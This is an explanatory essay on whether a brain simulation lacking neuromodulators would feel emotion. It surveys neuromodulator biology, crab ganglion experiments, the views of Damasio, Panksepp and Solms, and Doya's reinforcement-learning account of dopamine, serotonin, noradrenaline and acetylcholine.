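# Would a brain simulation without neuromodulators feel emotion?

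## What neuromodulators do and what a simulation could leave out

A brain simulation is a computer model that calculates how a brain's neurons act on one another over time. Suppose a simulation of a human brain included every neuron and synapse (the contact point where one neuron signals to another), but left out dopamine, serotonin, the brain's own opioids and the hormones that reach the brain through the blood. The simulated neurons would still fire, and still excite and inhibit their neighbours. Would the simulation feel fear, pleasure or grief?

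*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) counts neuromodulation among the crucial biological mechanisms but describes it as "still largely omitted from models". The question of whether a model without neuromodulators would feel emotion is hard to answer as it stands, partly because the word "emotion" covers several things and partly because a model can omit neuromodulators in more than one way.

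### Fast synapses and slow receptors

At a fast synapse, an electrical impulse reaches the end of a neuron's output fibre and opens channels that let calcium in. The calcium makes small packets of transmitter fuse with the cell's outer membrane and empty into the gap. The receptors on the receiving neuron are ion channels. When the transmitter binds to them, they open and charged particles flow through, which moves the neuron closer to firing or further from it. According to *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission* (Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser, 2024), the transmitter crosses only tens of nanometres, the signal arrives within about a millisecond, and it stays between the two neurons that form the synapse.

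A neuromodulator is a signalling chemical that changes how neurons respond to other inputs. Dopamine is the standard example. Its receptors are G protein-coupled receptors rather than channels. When dopamine binds to one on the outside of a neuron, a protein on the inside of the membrane sets off a chain of chemical reactions there. Those reactions can make the neuron easier or harder to fire, or change how strongly a given synapse affects it. The neuron may do nothing visible at the time, but it will respond differently to the next input.

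A common simplification makes the difference clearer. Write a neuron's firing rate as

r = f(g · Σ wᵢxᵢ − θ)

Here the xᵢ are the firing rates of the neurons that feed into it, the wᵢ are the strengths of their synapses, θ is a threshold, and f returns zero when the quantity in brackets is negative. The gain, g, is how strongly the output changes for a given change in input. Fast transmission supplies the x's, while a neuromodulator changes g, θ or the w's, often in many neurons at once. With a threshold of 10 and a gain of 1, a summed input of 12 produces an output of 2. With a gain of 1.5, the same input produces 8, while an input of 6 still produces nothing. A connectome, the map of neurons and the synapses between them, shows which of the w's exist but gives no value for g or θ.

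The route a chemical takes is separate from its effect. Wiring transmission is signalling along a fixed connection from one cell to another, chiefly through synapses. In volume transmission, the chemical diffuses through the fluid between cells and reaches receptors outside the synapse. The review *Volume Transmission in the Brain* recounts that researchers proposed this second route in the 1980s, after maps of brain tissue showed regions with many receptors for a transmitter but very few nerve endings to release it. The distance travelled varies considerably between chemicals.

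Neuromodulators mostly travel by volume transmission, but not always, and other transmitters sometimes do too. The same review cites a study of the human cortex in which 67% of the swellings that contain acetylcholine were associated with synapses; the figure for the rat is 15%. Glutamate and GABA, the main transmitters for fast signalling, also act outside the synapse in some circumstances.

### The main chemical families

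The table describes the best-known neuromodulator families in rough textbook terms. "Wanting" is the motivation to pursue a reward, and "liking" is the pleasure of having it.

| Chemical | Source | Reach | Time scale of effects | Part of emotion usually linked to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Midbrain | Striatum, prefrontal cortex, amygdala, hippocampus | Under a second to minutes | Wanting, effort |
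| Noradrenaline | Brainstem, chiefly the locus coeruleus | Most of the brain | Seconds to minutes | Arousal, alarm |
| Serotonin | Brainstem, the raphe nuclei | Most of the brain | Seconds to minutes or longer | Mood, response to threat |
| Acetylcholine | Basal forebrain, brainstem, local cells in the striatum | Cortex, hippocampus, thalamus, striatum | Milliseconds to minutes | Attention, arousal |
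| Opioid peptides | Neurons in many regions | Nearby cells, perhaps further through the cerebrospinal fluid | Seconds to hours | Liking, relief from pain |
| Hormones such as cortisol and oestradiol | Glands elsewhere in the body | Any brain cell with the right receptor, by way of the blood | Minutes to days | Stress, sexual motivation |

The last column is the least reliable. Biology does not support the popular labels of dopamine as the pleasure chemical and serotonin as the happiness chemical. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2026) lists mood, the body clock, feeding, social behaviour and the capacity of circuits to change among the things that serotonin influences. Dopamine has two families of receptor, which act mostly through opposite kinds of G protein, so one release can push two neighbouring neurons in opposite directions.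 Neurons that release a modulator often release other transmitters with it, in proportions that depend on how strongly the neuron is firing. A given feeling probably depends on several chemicals and circuits, so removing one chemical from a brain is unlikely to remove one feeling and leave the rest unchanged.

### One circuit, several outputs

Much of what neuroscientists know about modulators and wiring comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a group of about 26 neurons that controls a crab's stomach. Eve Marder of Brandeis University has studied it for decades in the species *Cancer borealis*. The neurons produce two rhythms that move the stomach muscles. The pyloric rhythm repeats about once a second and passes chewed food along. The gastric mill rhythm is slower and drives chewing. Many of the same neurons take part in both. More than 30 substances modulate the ganglion, and those that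 come from other neurons arrive through a single nerve. Experimenters can therefore cut or block that nerve to see what the wiring does by itself.

Hamood, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal*, removed modulatory input from 115 preparations. The pyloric rhythm slowed from an average of 1.2 cycles a second to 0.52, and the relative timing of the neurons shifted. After half an hour, only nine preparations had fallen silent. The group then followed 19 ganglia for six days and saw no return to the normal rhythm. *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness*, a later paper on the same kind of circuit, reports that the rhythm does recover. The disagreement matters for simulations because a living circuit that loses its modulators may adjust to the loss, which a model with fixed settings cannot do.

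Adding the chemicals back one at a time has different effects. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* reports that in ganglia that had lost their natural supply, the probability of finding the pyloric circuit in its regular rhythm was 0.39 with nothing added. It rose to 0.73 with the peptide RPCH, 0.69 with another peptide, proctolin, and 0.78 with oxotremorine, a drug that activates one class of acetylcholine receptor. With serotonin it fell to 0.27. The starting figure of 0.39 is low compared with a wider sample of 141 animals, in which about 70% of the recordings stayed regular after the nerve was blocked. Hamood and colleagues say that published illustrations of a modulator's effect have tended to come from ganglia with weak rhythms, where the effect is easier to see, and something similar may have happened here.

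According to Ronald Harris-Warrick's *Mechanisms for Neuromodulation of Biological Neural Networks*, modulators determine which cells are active, alter the strength of synapses, and change the intrinsic response of individual neurons. These three mechanisms correspond loosely to θ, w and g in the formula above. Their combined effect is hard to predict. In a lobster, for example, serotonin excites one of the pyloric neurons when the cell is isolated in a dish but inhibits it when it is in its circuit.

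Hormones also matter, and no wiring diagram includes them. Fickling, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation*, bathed the ganglion in a fixed dose of a peptide that can start the chewing rhythm. In salt water, the peptide started the rhythm only some of the time. It worked more often in blood from an unfed crab, and more often still in blood taken an hour after a meal. Blood alone never started the rhythm, and chemical analysis found none of the peptide in it. One or more other hormones must have strengthened the peptide's effect, so the circuit's response to the same signal depended on the state of the crab's body.

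Marder concludes in *Neuromodulation of neuronal circuits* (2012) that the connectome "provides a minimal structure" and that the chemical environment determines which working circuit results. The evidence for this is strong, though it comes from a stomach ganglion, which controls digestion rather than emotion. However, the wiring still produced some kind of rhythm in 106 of the 115 preparations that Hamood and colleagues cut off from their modulators.

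### What would be missing from an emotion

Felt affect is the experienced side of emotion and mood, as distinct from emotional behaviour and the bodily response. When a person is frightened, the behaviour is freezing or running, the bodily response includes a faster heartbeat and rising cortisol, and the felt affect is what the fear is like for that person.

Animal welfare researchers have to make these distinctions in practice. Sinmez and colleagues distinguish between an observable response, an internal biological state, a positive or negative evaluation, and conscious feeling. A withdrawal reflex does not establish pain. Heart rate and cortisol show that something has challenged the animal, but not how the animal experiences it. Pain scales are better tools, but the evidence for many of them is weak. Sinmez and colleagues cite a systematic review of 20 scales for farm animals, in which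 the evidence for 13 was low or very low in strength. There is even less to go on when judging whether a simulation feels, since a simulated pulse may race simply because a programmer wrote an equation for it.

Felt affect has several components that can vary separately. Valence is how good or bad a state feels. Arousal is how stirred up or subdued one feels. Contentment and elation are both pleasant, and differ mainly in arousal. Motivation is the pull towards or away from something. It doesn't always match valence, as when a smoker craves a cigarette that brings hardly any pleasure. Felt significance is the feeling that something matters or is personally meaningful. A stubbed toe and the news of a friend's death are both unpleasant, but only the news feels as though it matters.

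A simulation might lose some of these and keep others. It might also keep the behaviour that goes with one of them but not the experience. A simulated animal that works hard for simulated food is motivated in the behavioural sense, but whether it feels any desire for the food remains to be shown.

### Molecules, spread and effects

Every digital simulation leaves out the molecules. Dopamine in a computer is a number in memory, and nothing in the machine binds to a receptor. If felt affect depends on the substance itself, no digital simulation has it, however detailed the model is. A behavioural test could not settle the matter, because a sufficiently good simulation would behave as the brain does. The computer also contains no glutamate, sodium ions or living cells, so anyone who singles out dopamine needs to explain why missing neuromodulators matter more than everything else that is missing.

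A simulation may also leave out how the chemicals spread through space. Modellers can calculate a concentration for every point in the tissue, use one number for a whole region, or draw a direct link from each releasing neuron to each cell with a suitable receptor. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* shows that the last approach is feasible for a small worm. It combines data on anatomy, gene expression and receptor binding into a draft network of the worm's "wireless" peptide signals.

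Whether such a substitute loses anything depends on what the spread contributes. In the crab, the place of release can matter. According to *Neural circuit regulation by identified modulatory projection neurons*, applying a modulator to the whole ganglion sometimes reproduces the effect of its release from neurons, sometimes reproduces part of it, and sometimes does the opposite. This is a good argument for delivering the right dose to the right cells at the right time, but a list of links might do that as well as diffusion. The claim that diffusion itself contributes to feeling needs a further argument. Sinmez and colleagues point out that artificial neural networks can also use diffusion-like signals, which improve learning when feedback is delayed or sparse. They conclude that diffusion alone does not establish experience, although it may contribute to experience in animals.

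Leaving out the effects on neurons, by contrast, makes the simulated activity itself differ from the brain's, because gain, thresholds and synaptic strengths no longer shift with the chemical state. The crab's rhythm similarly changed when the nerve was cut. Experiments can help here because drugs block particular neuromodulators and some people and animals lack one.

Even a simulation without neuromodulators needs a gain and a threshold for every model neuron. If the modeller fits these values to recordings from a living brain, they already reflect the modulators present during the recording, and the simulation stays in that one state, whether calm or alarmed. If the modeller uses values from neurons that no modulator has reached, the result will look more like the isolated ganglion. "No dopamine" can therefore mean a brain fixed in a single mood or a brain severely depleted, and there is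 no reason to expect the same answer about emotion for both.

### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues adopt a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation matches a brain's outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs because it implements the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail. In ordinary use, "simulation" covers both. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a large language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The distinction matters for emotion because a program could produce moving descriptions of sadness without any internal process that works like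 those in a sad brain.

Zanichelli and colleagues also grade models by how much neuromodulation they include. The scale runs from none, to a single modulator such as dopamine, to several that interact, to interacting systems with feedback. They require the last level for a "minimal brain emulation", so a model with every neuron and synapse but no neuromodulators does not qualify, however accurate its connectome. A model that reproduces the effects of neuromodulators without simulating the molecules could still qualify, because the level of detail is a matter of choice. They consider it an open empirical question whether hormones, peptides and diffusion are necessary, and they do not address consciousness.

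In *Understanding Brains*, Marder (2015) argues against putting every detail into a model, because each one brings its own approximations and unknowns, and the model can become more wrong as it becomes more realistic. She would rather learn which details matter for a given brain function and which a model can ignore as a first approximation. People disagree about which details matter for felt affect.

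Some hold that diffuse chemical signalling is part of feeling, so a simulation of the wiring alone would not feel emotion, however well it behaved. Others hold that the chemistry supports feeling in animals but that anything with the same effects could replace it. Functionalists naturally take this view, since they think mental states depend on what a system's parts do, whatever they are made of. Still others hold that feeling requires the actual chemistry or a living body, so including neuromodulators in a simulation would make no difference to whether it feels.

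## The view that diffuse chemical signalling is part of feeling itself

Antonio Damasio, a neuroscientist at the University of Southern California, has argued since the early 1990s that consciousness begins with feelings such as hunger and pain. He thinks feelings are experiences of the body's condition, so what fear feels like depends partly on the racing heart. In *Non-Synaptic Transmission and the Foundations of Affect*, Carvalho and Damasio (2019) argue that chemical signals that bypass synapses make "a fundamental contribution" to interoception, the sensing of the body's interior, and so to the capacity to feel. Damasio and his colleague Gil Carvalho released the paper as a preprint, without peer review, but Damasio has since defended the idea in peer-reviewed journals.

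Non-synaptic transmission is a broader term than volume transmission because it also includes hormones in the blood, gases such as nitric oxide, and ions that build up around active neurons.

### From sponges to the vagus nerve

The argument begins with evolution. Sponges have no neurons or synapses, yet their cells signal to one another with GABA, glutamate, acetylcholine and serotonin. Acetylcholine may be three billion years old, whereas animals appeared about 600 million years ago. Carvalho and Damasio think these chemicals probably first acted in or on the cells that made them, later passed between cells through the surrounding fluid, and only much later crossed synapses. They admit that sponges may once have had neurons and lost them, but bacteria use several of the same chemicals, so those chemicals are older than neurons either way.

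Synapses are faster and more accurate than the older method, diffuse chemical signalling. Carvalho and Damasio think the older method survived because it needs fewer resources when one cell has to influence many. A cell can release a chemical to thousands of others without growing a fibre to each of them. A nearby cell can start responding to the chemical by putting more receptors on its surface, which takes less time and energy than building a synapse.

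Many nerve fibres have a fatty sheath called myelin, which speeds up electrical impulses and keeps chemicals away from the fibre. Fibres without myelin are exposed along their whole length, so serotonin, acetylcholine and other substances can change their activity far from any synapse. Most of the fibres that carry signals from the internal organs lack myelin. *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* (Singer and Damasio, 2025) reports that about 80% of the fibres in the vagus nerve, which connects the brainstem to the heart, lungs, gut and other organs, are unmyelinated. Within the brain, unmyelinated fibres are abundant in the brainstem and the limbic regions associated with emotion, while the main pathways for movement and perception are heavily myelinated.

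The blood-brain barrier also has gaps where bodily signals arrive. Over most of the brain, tightly sealed vessel walls keep large molecules in the blood away from neurons. Carvalho and Damasio describe an experiment in which a labelled blood protein, injected into a vein, leaked into the spinal ganglia, the clusters of sensory cells beside the spinal cord. It entered the part of each ganglion that holds the cell bodies but not the part that holds mainly fibres. The area postrema, a small brainstem region that detects toxins in the blood and can trigger vomiting, also lacks the barrier.

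The neurons that monitor the body are immersed in its chemistry, which alters how they fire. Singer and Damasio call this a "comingling" of body and nerve signals. Vision has nothing quite like this, since an apple affects the eye only through reflected light, whereas the blood's acidity acts on the cells that register it. *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious* quotes Damasio's further point that the body entirely contains the nervous system, and that nothing comparable is true of the outside world.

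*Interoception and the origin of feelings*, a 2021 synthesis by Carvalho and Damasio, concludes that the direct interaction between the body and the nervous system, which the outward-facing senses lack, "plausibly" explains why feelings have a quality and belong to a subject. The anatomy behind the earlier steps is well documented, but it doesn't establish this last step, which is a hypothesis about consciousness. Even if chemicals and nerve impulses mix in the vagus nerve, it remains an open question why anyone would feel the mixture.

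Carvalho and Damasio also argue that the chemicals' role is to convey the body's condition to the nervous system. Dopamine does something different when midbrain neurons release it in the forebrain, so a simulation could model forebrain dopamine in great detail and still omit everything Carvalho and Damasio think feeling starts from.

### Panksepp's emotional systems

Jaak Panksepp, who founded affective neuroscience, held that mammals inherit a small number of emotional systems, all located beneath the cortex. He capitalised their names to distinguish them from the everyday words: SEEKING, FEAR, RAGE, LUST, CARE, PANIC (the distress of separation) and PLAY. Particular neuropeptides help to distinguish each system. In his scheme, corticotropin-releasing factor promotes FEAR, substance P promotes RAGE, and opioids and oxytocin reduce PANIC. Solms (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness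 and the Free Energy Principle*, calls these substances the "command neuromodulators" of the emotions.

If Panksepp is right, removing the peptides from a simulation would weaken its emotions and also remove part of what makes fear a different emotion from separation distress.

Much of his evidence came from using electrodes to stimulate regions beneath the cortex. Stimulating certain regions makes an animal attack, flee or explore in an organised way, and the animal treats the stimulation as rewarding at some sites and aversive at others. Sinmez and colleagues accept that this shows positive and negative valuation, but think further argument is needed to show conscious feeling. Solms replies that people who receive similar stimulation during brain surgery say what they feel, and that nobody has a better way to prove what another person feels.

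Solms also cites evidence from children born with almost no cortex, a condition called hydranencephaly. He quotes the neuroscientist Björn Merker, who spent a week with five affected families on a trip to Disney World. The children, aged between ten months and five years, smiled, laughed, cried, and preferred some toys and tunes to others. Some had absence seizures, and parents could tell when the child was "off talking with the angels" and when the child was back, so these children were presumably conscious the rest of the time. Merker's evidence is informal, and smiling doesn't prove feeling, but his observations are hard to reconcile with the idea that all feeling comes from the cortex.

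All of this evidence concerns where emotion arises, and we can learn much less from it about the chemistry. The regions beneath the cortex contain fast synapses as well as peptides, and an electrode that makes neurons fire drives both. In *When does consciousness arise?*, Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026) list the chemicals at work in the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region that they consider central to feeling. These include opioids, neurotensin and serotonin-like transmitters, as well as glutamate and GABA. To show that the peptides are part of an emotion, an experiment would have to change the peptides without changing the wiring.

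### Solms and felt uncertainty

Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town who worked with Panksepp, has tried to explain what feeling is for. He starts by observing that people can perceive and learn unconsciously, whereas an unfelt feeling is close to a contradiction. He therefore thinks theories of consciousness went wrong by starting with vision.

Every living thing has to keep certain quantities, such as temperature and water, within limits. Reflexes can do this when circumstances are predictable. The body regulates blood pressure without the person feeling anything, and Solms doesn't think a thermostat feels anything either. Feeling arises when an animal with several needs meets a situation that its reflexes don't cover and has to choose. Solms calls consciousness "felt uncertainty". In his account, uncertainty about meeting a need feels bad when it grows and good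 when it shrinks.

The mathematics comes from Karl Friston's free energy principle. In outline, an organism survives by staying within a limited range of states, and its brain helps by predicting incoming signals. When a signal differs from the prediction, the difference is a prediction error, and the brain can either revise its belief or act to change the signal. How far it should revise depends on how reliable the error is. The measure of reliability is precision, which is one divided by the variance of the signal. A simplified form of the rule is

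change in belief = k × precision × prediction error

where k is a constant that sets the overall size of the steps. Suppose the brain estimates body temperature at 37.0°C and a signal arrives that indicates 38.0°C. The error is 1.0. With k at 0.1 and a precision of 2, the estimate rises by 0.2 to 37.2°C. With a precision of 8, the same signal raises it by 0.8 to 37.8°C. The signal hasn't changed, but the brain takes it four times as seriously.

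In Solms's account, the brainstem sets precision by releasing neuromodulators, including dopamine, noradrenaline, serotonin and acetylcholine. Their effect is much like the change in gain described in the previous section. They also help to determine which need comes first, since an animal can't attend to every need at once. As a rough illustration, suppose the error is 3 units for hunger and 2 for thirst. At equal precision, hunger has the larger weighted error. If the precision of the thirst signal doubles, perhaps because the animal has just come within reach of water, the weighted error for thirst rises to 4, compared with 3 for hunger, and thirst takes priority.

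Sal-Sarria and colleagues distinguish two brainstem systems. The arousal network keeps the brain awake and responsive, while the periaqueductal grey makes states good or bad. They cite reports that damage confined to the periaqueductal grey leaves an animal awake but with an "affective blank stare". If the two systems really are separable in this way, a simulation could have a working arousal system and still lack valence.

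A simulation with no neuromodulators could still calculate prediction errors, but unless something else adjusted the precisions, a one-degree error would carry the same weight in every situation, and thirst could take priority over hunger only by growing stronger. On Solms's account, this would fundamentally impair feeling, because the function of feeling is to set priorities among needs.

But a programmer could supply the missing adjustment with a variable called "precision", without simulating dopamine. Solms accepts this substitution. He regards experience and brain activity as two appearances of one underlying function, as lightning and thunder are two appearances of an electrical discharge, and he remarks that walking doesn't necessarily require legs. Sinmez and colleagues report that Solms and others have since described a design for an artificial agent that manages its own needs with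 incomplete information. The proposed test is whether the agent comes to prefer places that it associates with pleasure. Nobody has reported an agent that passes, and the designers acknowledge that passing would not by itself prove that the agent has experiences.

Solms therefore disagrees with anyone who ties feeling to the chemicals themselves. Sal-Sarria and colleagues cite Singer and Damasio with approval and suggest that the mixing of body and nerve signals extends to the periaqueductal grey, so the two sides largely agree about anatomy. They differ over whether the anatomy is one way of producing feeling or part of what feeling is.

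### Overlap and speed

Carvalho and Damasio rely heavily on the fact that diffuse signalling, unmyelinated fibres and gaps in the blood-brain barrier tend to occur together, in regions that deal with the body and emotion. This overlap is real but has a simpler explanation. Digestion, temperature and salt balance change slowly, so the nerves that monitor them gain little from resource-intensive myelin insulation and fast synapses. If feelings are largely about the body, they will depend on those same nerves. Diffuse signalling would then accompany feeling without contributing to it.

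Diffuse signalling is also common in processes that nobody thinks involve feeling. Carvalho and Damasio's examples include dopamine that may help the retina adjust to light and dark, dopamine that helps regulate blood flow in the cortex, and GABA that passes between cells in the pancreas. The retina example is hard to reconcile with the 2021 synthesis, which contrasts interoception with the outward-facing senses. Parkinson's disease also poses a problem. Carvalho and Damasio say the drug L-dopa relieves it because neurons that don't normally make dopamine convert the drug and release the dopamine outside synapses. But the drug's best-known benefit is easier movement, which their scheme assigns to fast synaptic transmission.

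Some bodily signals have all the features that this view links to feeling, yet go unfelt. The gut's own nervous system uses diffuse signalling extensively, but most of digestion is not felt. The same is true of blood pressure. A defender can reasonably answer that diffuse signalling is only one ingredient of feeling, and Carvalho and Damasio do describe it as a contribution. But then some further condition must separate felt from unfelt signals, and the overlap between diffuse signalling and feeling does not show what it is.

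Researchers could test this view by blocking the receptors along the unmyelinated fibres, leaving the synapses working, and asking people whether hunger or nausea felt different. If the feeling faded while the synapses carried as much information about the body as before, Carvalho and Damasio's case would be much stronger. Such a study would have little earlier research to build on. Singer and Damasio say that few studies have characterised the molecules involved. They also propose that unmyelinated fibres influence their neighbours through electric fields (ephaptic coupling), but acknowledge that nobody has confirmed this in the interoceptive system.

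Non-synaptic transmission may also be too slow to be part of some feelings. Carvalho and Damasio write that it takes seconds, minutes or hours, whereas synaptic transmission takes milliseconds or less. They suggest that moods and "plenty of feelings" can tolerate this slowness. An afternoon's gloom and the malaise of an infection fit this well, but a driver's fear when a lorry swerves into the lane does not, because it seems to arrive almost at once.

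Singer and Damasio partly answer this by assigning urgent alarm signals to the spinal pathways and the body's ordinary condition to the vagus nerve. They also describe the feeling of fear as a pattern of bodily changes, which take time to develop. Perhaps the driver startles and brakes first, then feels fear a second or two later. This could be tested, though many people would say that they were frightened before their heart began to pound. Alternatively, neuromodulators already in place may shape sudden fear without having to transmit it, by determining how strongly a fast signal affects the driver. That would explain why an anxious person reacts more to the same lorry.

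### Diffusion without a living body

Sinmez and colleagues apply a general test to each mechanism that researchers have linked to feeling. If an engineer can build the mechanism into an artificial system, and there is no independent evidence that the system feels, finding the mechanism in an animal is not enough to show that the animal feels. They do not accept diffusion as a marker of consciousness because artificial networks can have diffusing signals without any independent evidence that they feel. They add that the number of nerve endings or receptors involved in volume transmission doesn't measure consciousness, and that it is more useful to ask which cells a signal reaches, how long it lasts, and whether it changes later behaviour or the regulation of the body.

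This is a good objection to the claim that diffusion is sufficient for feeling. But a simulation of wiring alone raises the question of whether diffusion is necessary, and an unfeeling network with diffusion wouldn't settle that, just as a car that fails to start with a full tank still needs petrol. Sinmez and colleagues say that building a process artificially does not show that a conscious animal could do without it, and they leave open whether the artificial systems are conscious.

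Singer and Damasio's further argument against artificial systems concerns the type of signal. Myelinated neurons communicate mainly in all-or-nothing impulses, which resemble the binary states of a digital computer. Unmyelinated neurons can also pass on small, graded changes in voltage, which they compare to analogue signalling. They think current artificial intelligence copies the first kind much better than the second. This seems a fair description of most artificial networks, but it is a weaker argument about brain simulation, since a digital computer can approximate a graded voltage as finely as the modeller wants. Singer and Damasio say that digital systems can sometimes produce analogue-like behaviour, though this takes a lot of computation. That is a practical obstacle, and it doesn't show that the result would lack feeling.

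Damasio's better reply to Sinmez and colleagues is that diffusion was never supposed to be enough for feeling by itself. In an animal, a diffusing signal carries information about the condition of a body that can starve, overheat or suffocate, whereas in an artificial network it adjusts learning on some task. In Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), Damasio says that artificial devices have no hunger or thirst, and that a computer with a power supply is not at risk of dying. Asked whether a vulnerable robot body could lead to consciousness, he says it could, "but not like our consciousness."

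The reply meets the objection, but it also makes diffusion less important. If feeling depends on having a vulnerable body, diffuse chemicals matter mainly because they carry information about the body's condition to the nervous system, and something else might be able to do that. Damasio could insist that body chemistry has to touch neurons directly, but he would then have to explain what contact adds to the information it delivers. His answer about the robot also suggests that he doesn't regard human chemistry as the only possibility. Whether a simulated body would count is disputed too. Either way, adding neuromodulators to a simulated brain would not be enough for Damasio if the brain had no body to regulate. A much cruder model that had to keep a vulnerable body going might come closer to feeling something.

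## The view that the chemistry serves feeling but could be replaced

If Solms is right that a program could adjust precision without any dopamine, then the chemistry matters for its effects, and anything with the same effects could replace it. People who accept this disagree about what those effects are. On the control account, neuromodulators adjust how the brain learns and chooses, and emotion consists largely of those adjustments. On the cognitive account, the cortex assembles feelings from perceptions, memories and bodily signals, all of which neuromodulators influence. A simulation that left out the effects of neuromodulators would lose more on the control account than on the cognitive one.

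### Doya's four signals

Kenji Doya, a computational neuroscientist, based his version of the control account on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. These programs have settings that determine, for example, how quickly they learn. Engineers usually tune the settings by hand, and a program tuned for one task may fail at another. In *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion*, Doya (1999) observes that even the most primitive animals adapt to unfamiliar surroundings without anyone tuning them, and he suggests that neuromodulators adjust the equivalent settings in animals.

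The central quantity in reinforcement learning is the value of a situation, which is the total reward that the learner can expect from it. Later rewards count for less:

V = the average expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that is three steps away is worth 7.29 now. With γ at 0.5, it is worth only 1.25. A learner that could take an immediate reward of 2 instead would wait for the 10 at the first setting but take the 2 at the second.

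After each step, the learner compares what happened with what it expected:

δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(current situation)

This difference, δ, is the reward prediction error. It is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse. The learner then corrects its estimate:

new V = old V + αδ

The learning rate, α, determines the size of the correction. Suppose the learner expects 4, receives 6, and nothing further follows. The error is 2. With α at 0.1 the new estimate is 4.2, and with α at 0.5 it is 5.

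The learner also has to choose between actions. If it always took the one that looked best, it would never discover that another had become better. A common solution is the softmax rule, which gives the probability of choosing option i:

P(i) = exp(βqᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βqⱼ)

Each q is the estimated value of an option, and β, the inverse temperature, determines how strongly the values influence the choice. If two options are valued at 1.0 and 0.5, a learner with β at 0 picks between them at random. With β at 1, it chooses the better option about 62% of the time, and with β at 5, about 92% of the time. The values and connections stay the same throughout. β multiplies the values much as gain multiplies the inputs to a neuron.

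Doya matched a neuromodulator to each of the four quantities. He kept this scheme in a widely cited 2002 paper. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, part of an online textbook from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, summarises that paper.

| Chemical | Quantity | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Reward prediction error, δ | The learner raises its estimate |
| Serotonin | Discount factor, γ | Distant rewards count for more |
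| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature, β | Choices become less random |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate, α | New experience replaces old estimates faster |

Dopamine carries the learning signal, while the other chemicals set how the learner weighs future rewards, learns and chooses.

Doya briefly connects all this to emotion. Neuroscientists had mostly studied emotion as an emergency programme that makes an animal flee or freeze. He thinks emotion also tunes learning, and that many affective disorders occur when learning systems run out of control. A very low γ, for example, produces impulsive behaviour because long-term consequences hardly count.

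### Later evidence on the mapping

Lee, Liebana and colleagues (2024), in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, build on Doya's scheme but call it potentially too simple. The dopamine part has the best support. Over decades of experiments, researchers have found midbrain dopamine neurons that fire more when a reward exceeds the prediction, stay at their baseline when it matches, and fire less when it falls short. But dopamine neurons vary, and dopamine also plays a part in movement and motivation, so a single error signal can't fully explain what dopamine does.

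The evidence on acetylcholine fits reasonably well. Acetylcholine affects how readily synapses change, and blocking it increases the influence of prior knowledge and reduces that of new sensory information, roughly as a lower learning rate would. Some theorists now think acetylcholine reflects how uncertain an animal expects its surroundings to be, and that learning speeds up or slows down accordingly.

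The direction of noradrenaline's effect depends on how neurons release it. Doya relied on evidence about short bursts, which go with focused behaviour and therefore with a high β. A high background level goes with distraction and trying other options. Lee and colleagues use the background level, so in their scheme more noradrenaline means a lower β. In the example above, a rise in noradrenaline would lower the chance of choosing the better option from 92% towards 62% in their scheme, but raise it in Doya's original version.

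Serotonin's role has proved the hardest to identify, though Doya's idea did lead to a productive series of experiments. *The differential effect of optogenetic serotonergic manipulation on sustained motor actions* recounts that serotonin release rises while rats wait for a delayed reward. The animals gave up early more often when experimenters inhibited the serotonin neurons with drugs, and waited longer when experimenters activated the neurons with light. A higher γ would make an animal wait longer, but so would greater confidence that the food is coming. Miyazaki (2024), in *Serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus encode probability rather than value*, favours the second explanation for her group's results.

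Researchers have made many rival proposals about what serotonin does. Harkin, Grossman and colleagues (2025), in *A prospective code for value in the serotonin system*, argue that serotonin neurons signal how much future reward to expect, which makes serotonin more like V than γ. Priestley, Mahmoodi and colleagues (2026), in *Activity in human dorsal raphe nucleus signals changes in behavioural policy*, gave people a task modelled on foraging, in which people do better by being choosier when good opportunities are common. Activity in the dorsal raphe, a major source of serotonin, signalled when people became more or less choosy, and no other neuromodulatory nucleus did so. They still describe "little consensus" about what the region does. According to *Temporal derivative computation in the dorsal raphe network*, researchers have linked serotonin to every component of classical reinforcement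 learning.

The proposals imply different losses for a simulation. A simulated person with no signal for γ would be unable to become more or less patient, while one with no signal for how rewarding the surroundings are would lose something closer to mood.

A single brain-wide setting may also be a poor substitute for a neuromodulator. *Serotonergic control of valence processing in amygdalo- striaterminalis circuits* describes experiments on two connected regions, the central amygdala and the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, whose neurons respond differently to good and bad stimuli. Activating serotonin fibres in the bed nucleus while a stimulus was present made these responses more distinct. Activating them in the central amygdala made the responses less distinct, although this effect reversed once the stimulus had ended. A simulation that replaced serotonin with one number for the whole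 brain could not reproduce this pattern, but one that used a separate number for each region, changing over time, might.

Engineers can certainly rebuild some of the control. Lee and colleagues gave a program a row of simulated slot machines whose payouts changed without warning. The program was an ensemble of learners. It estimated expected uncertainty from the scatter of the payouts, and unexpected uncertainty from how much the learners disagreed with one another. It then set

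α = unexpected / (unexpected + expected)

β = 1 / unexpected (averaged over the options)

Suppose both options have an expected uncertainty of 3 and an unexpected uncertainty of 1. Then α is 0.25 and β is 1. If the machines change and the unexpected uncertainty rises to 3, α rises to 0.5 and β falls to 1/3, so the program learns faster and chooses the better option in the earlier example only 54% of the time. Lee and colleagues report that the method was effective. The program contains nothing chemical, but like an animal, it changes how it learns and chooses when its predictions fail.

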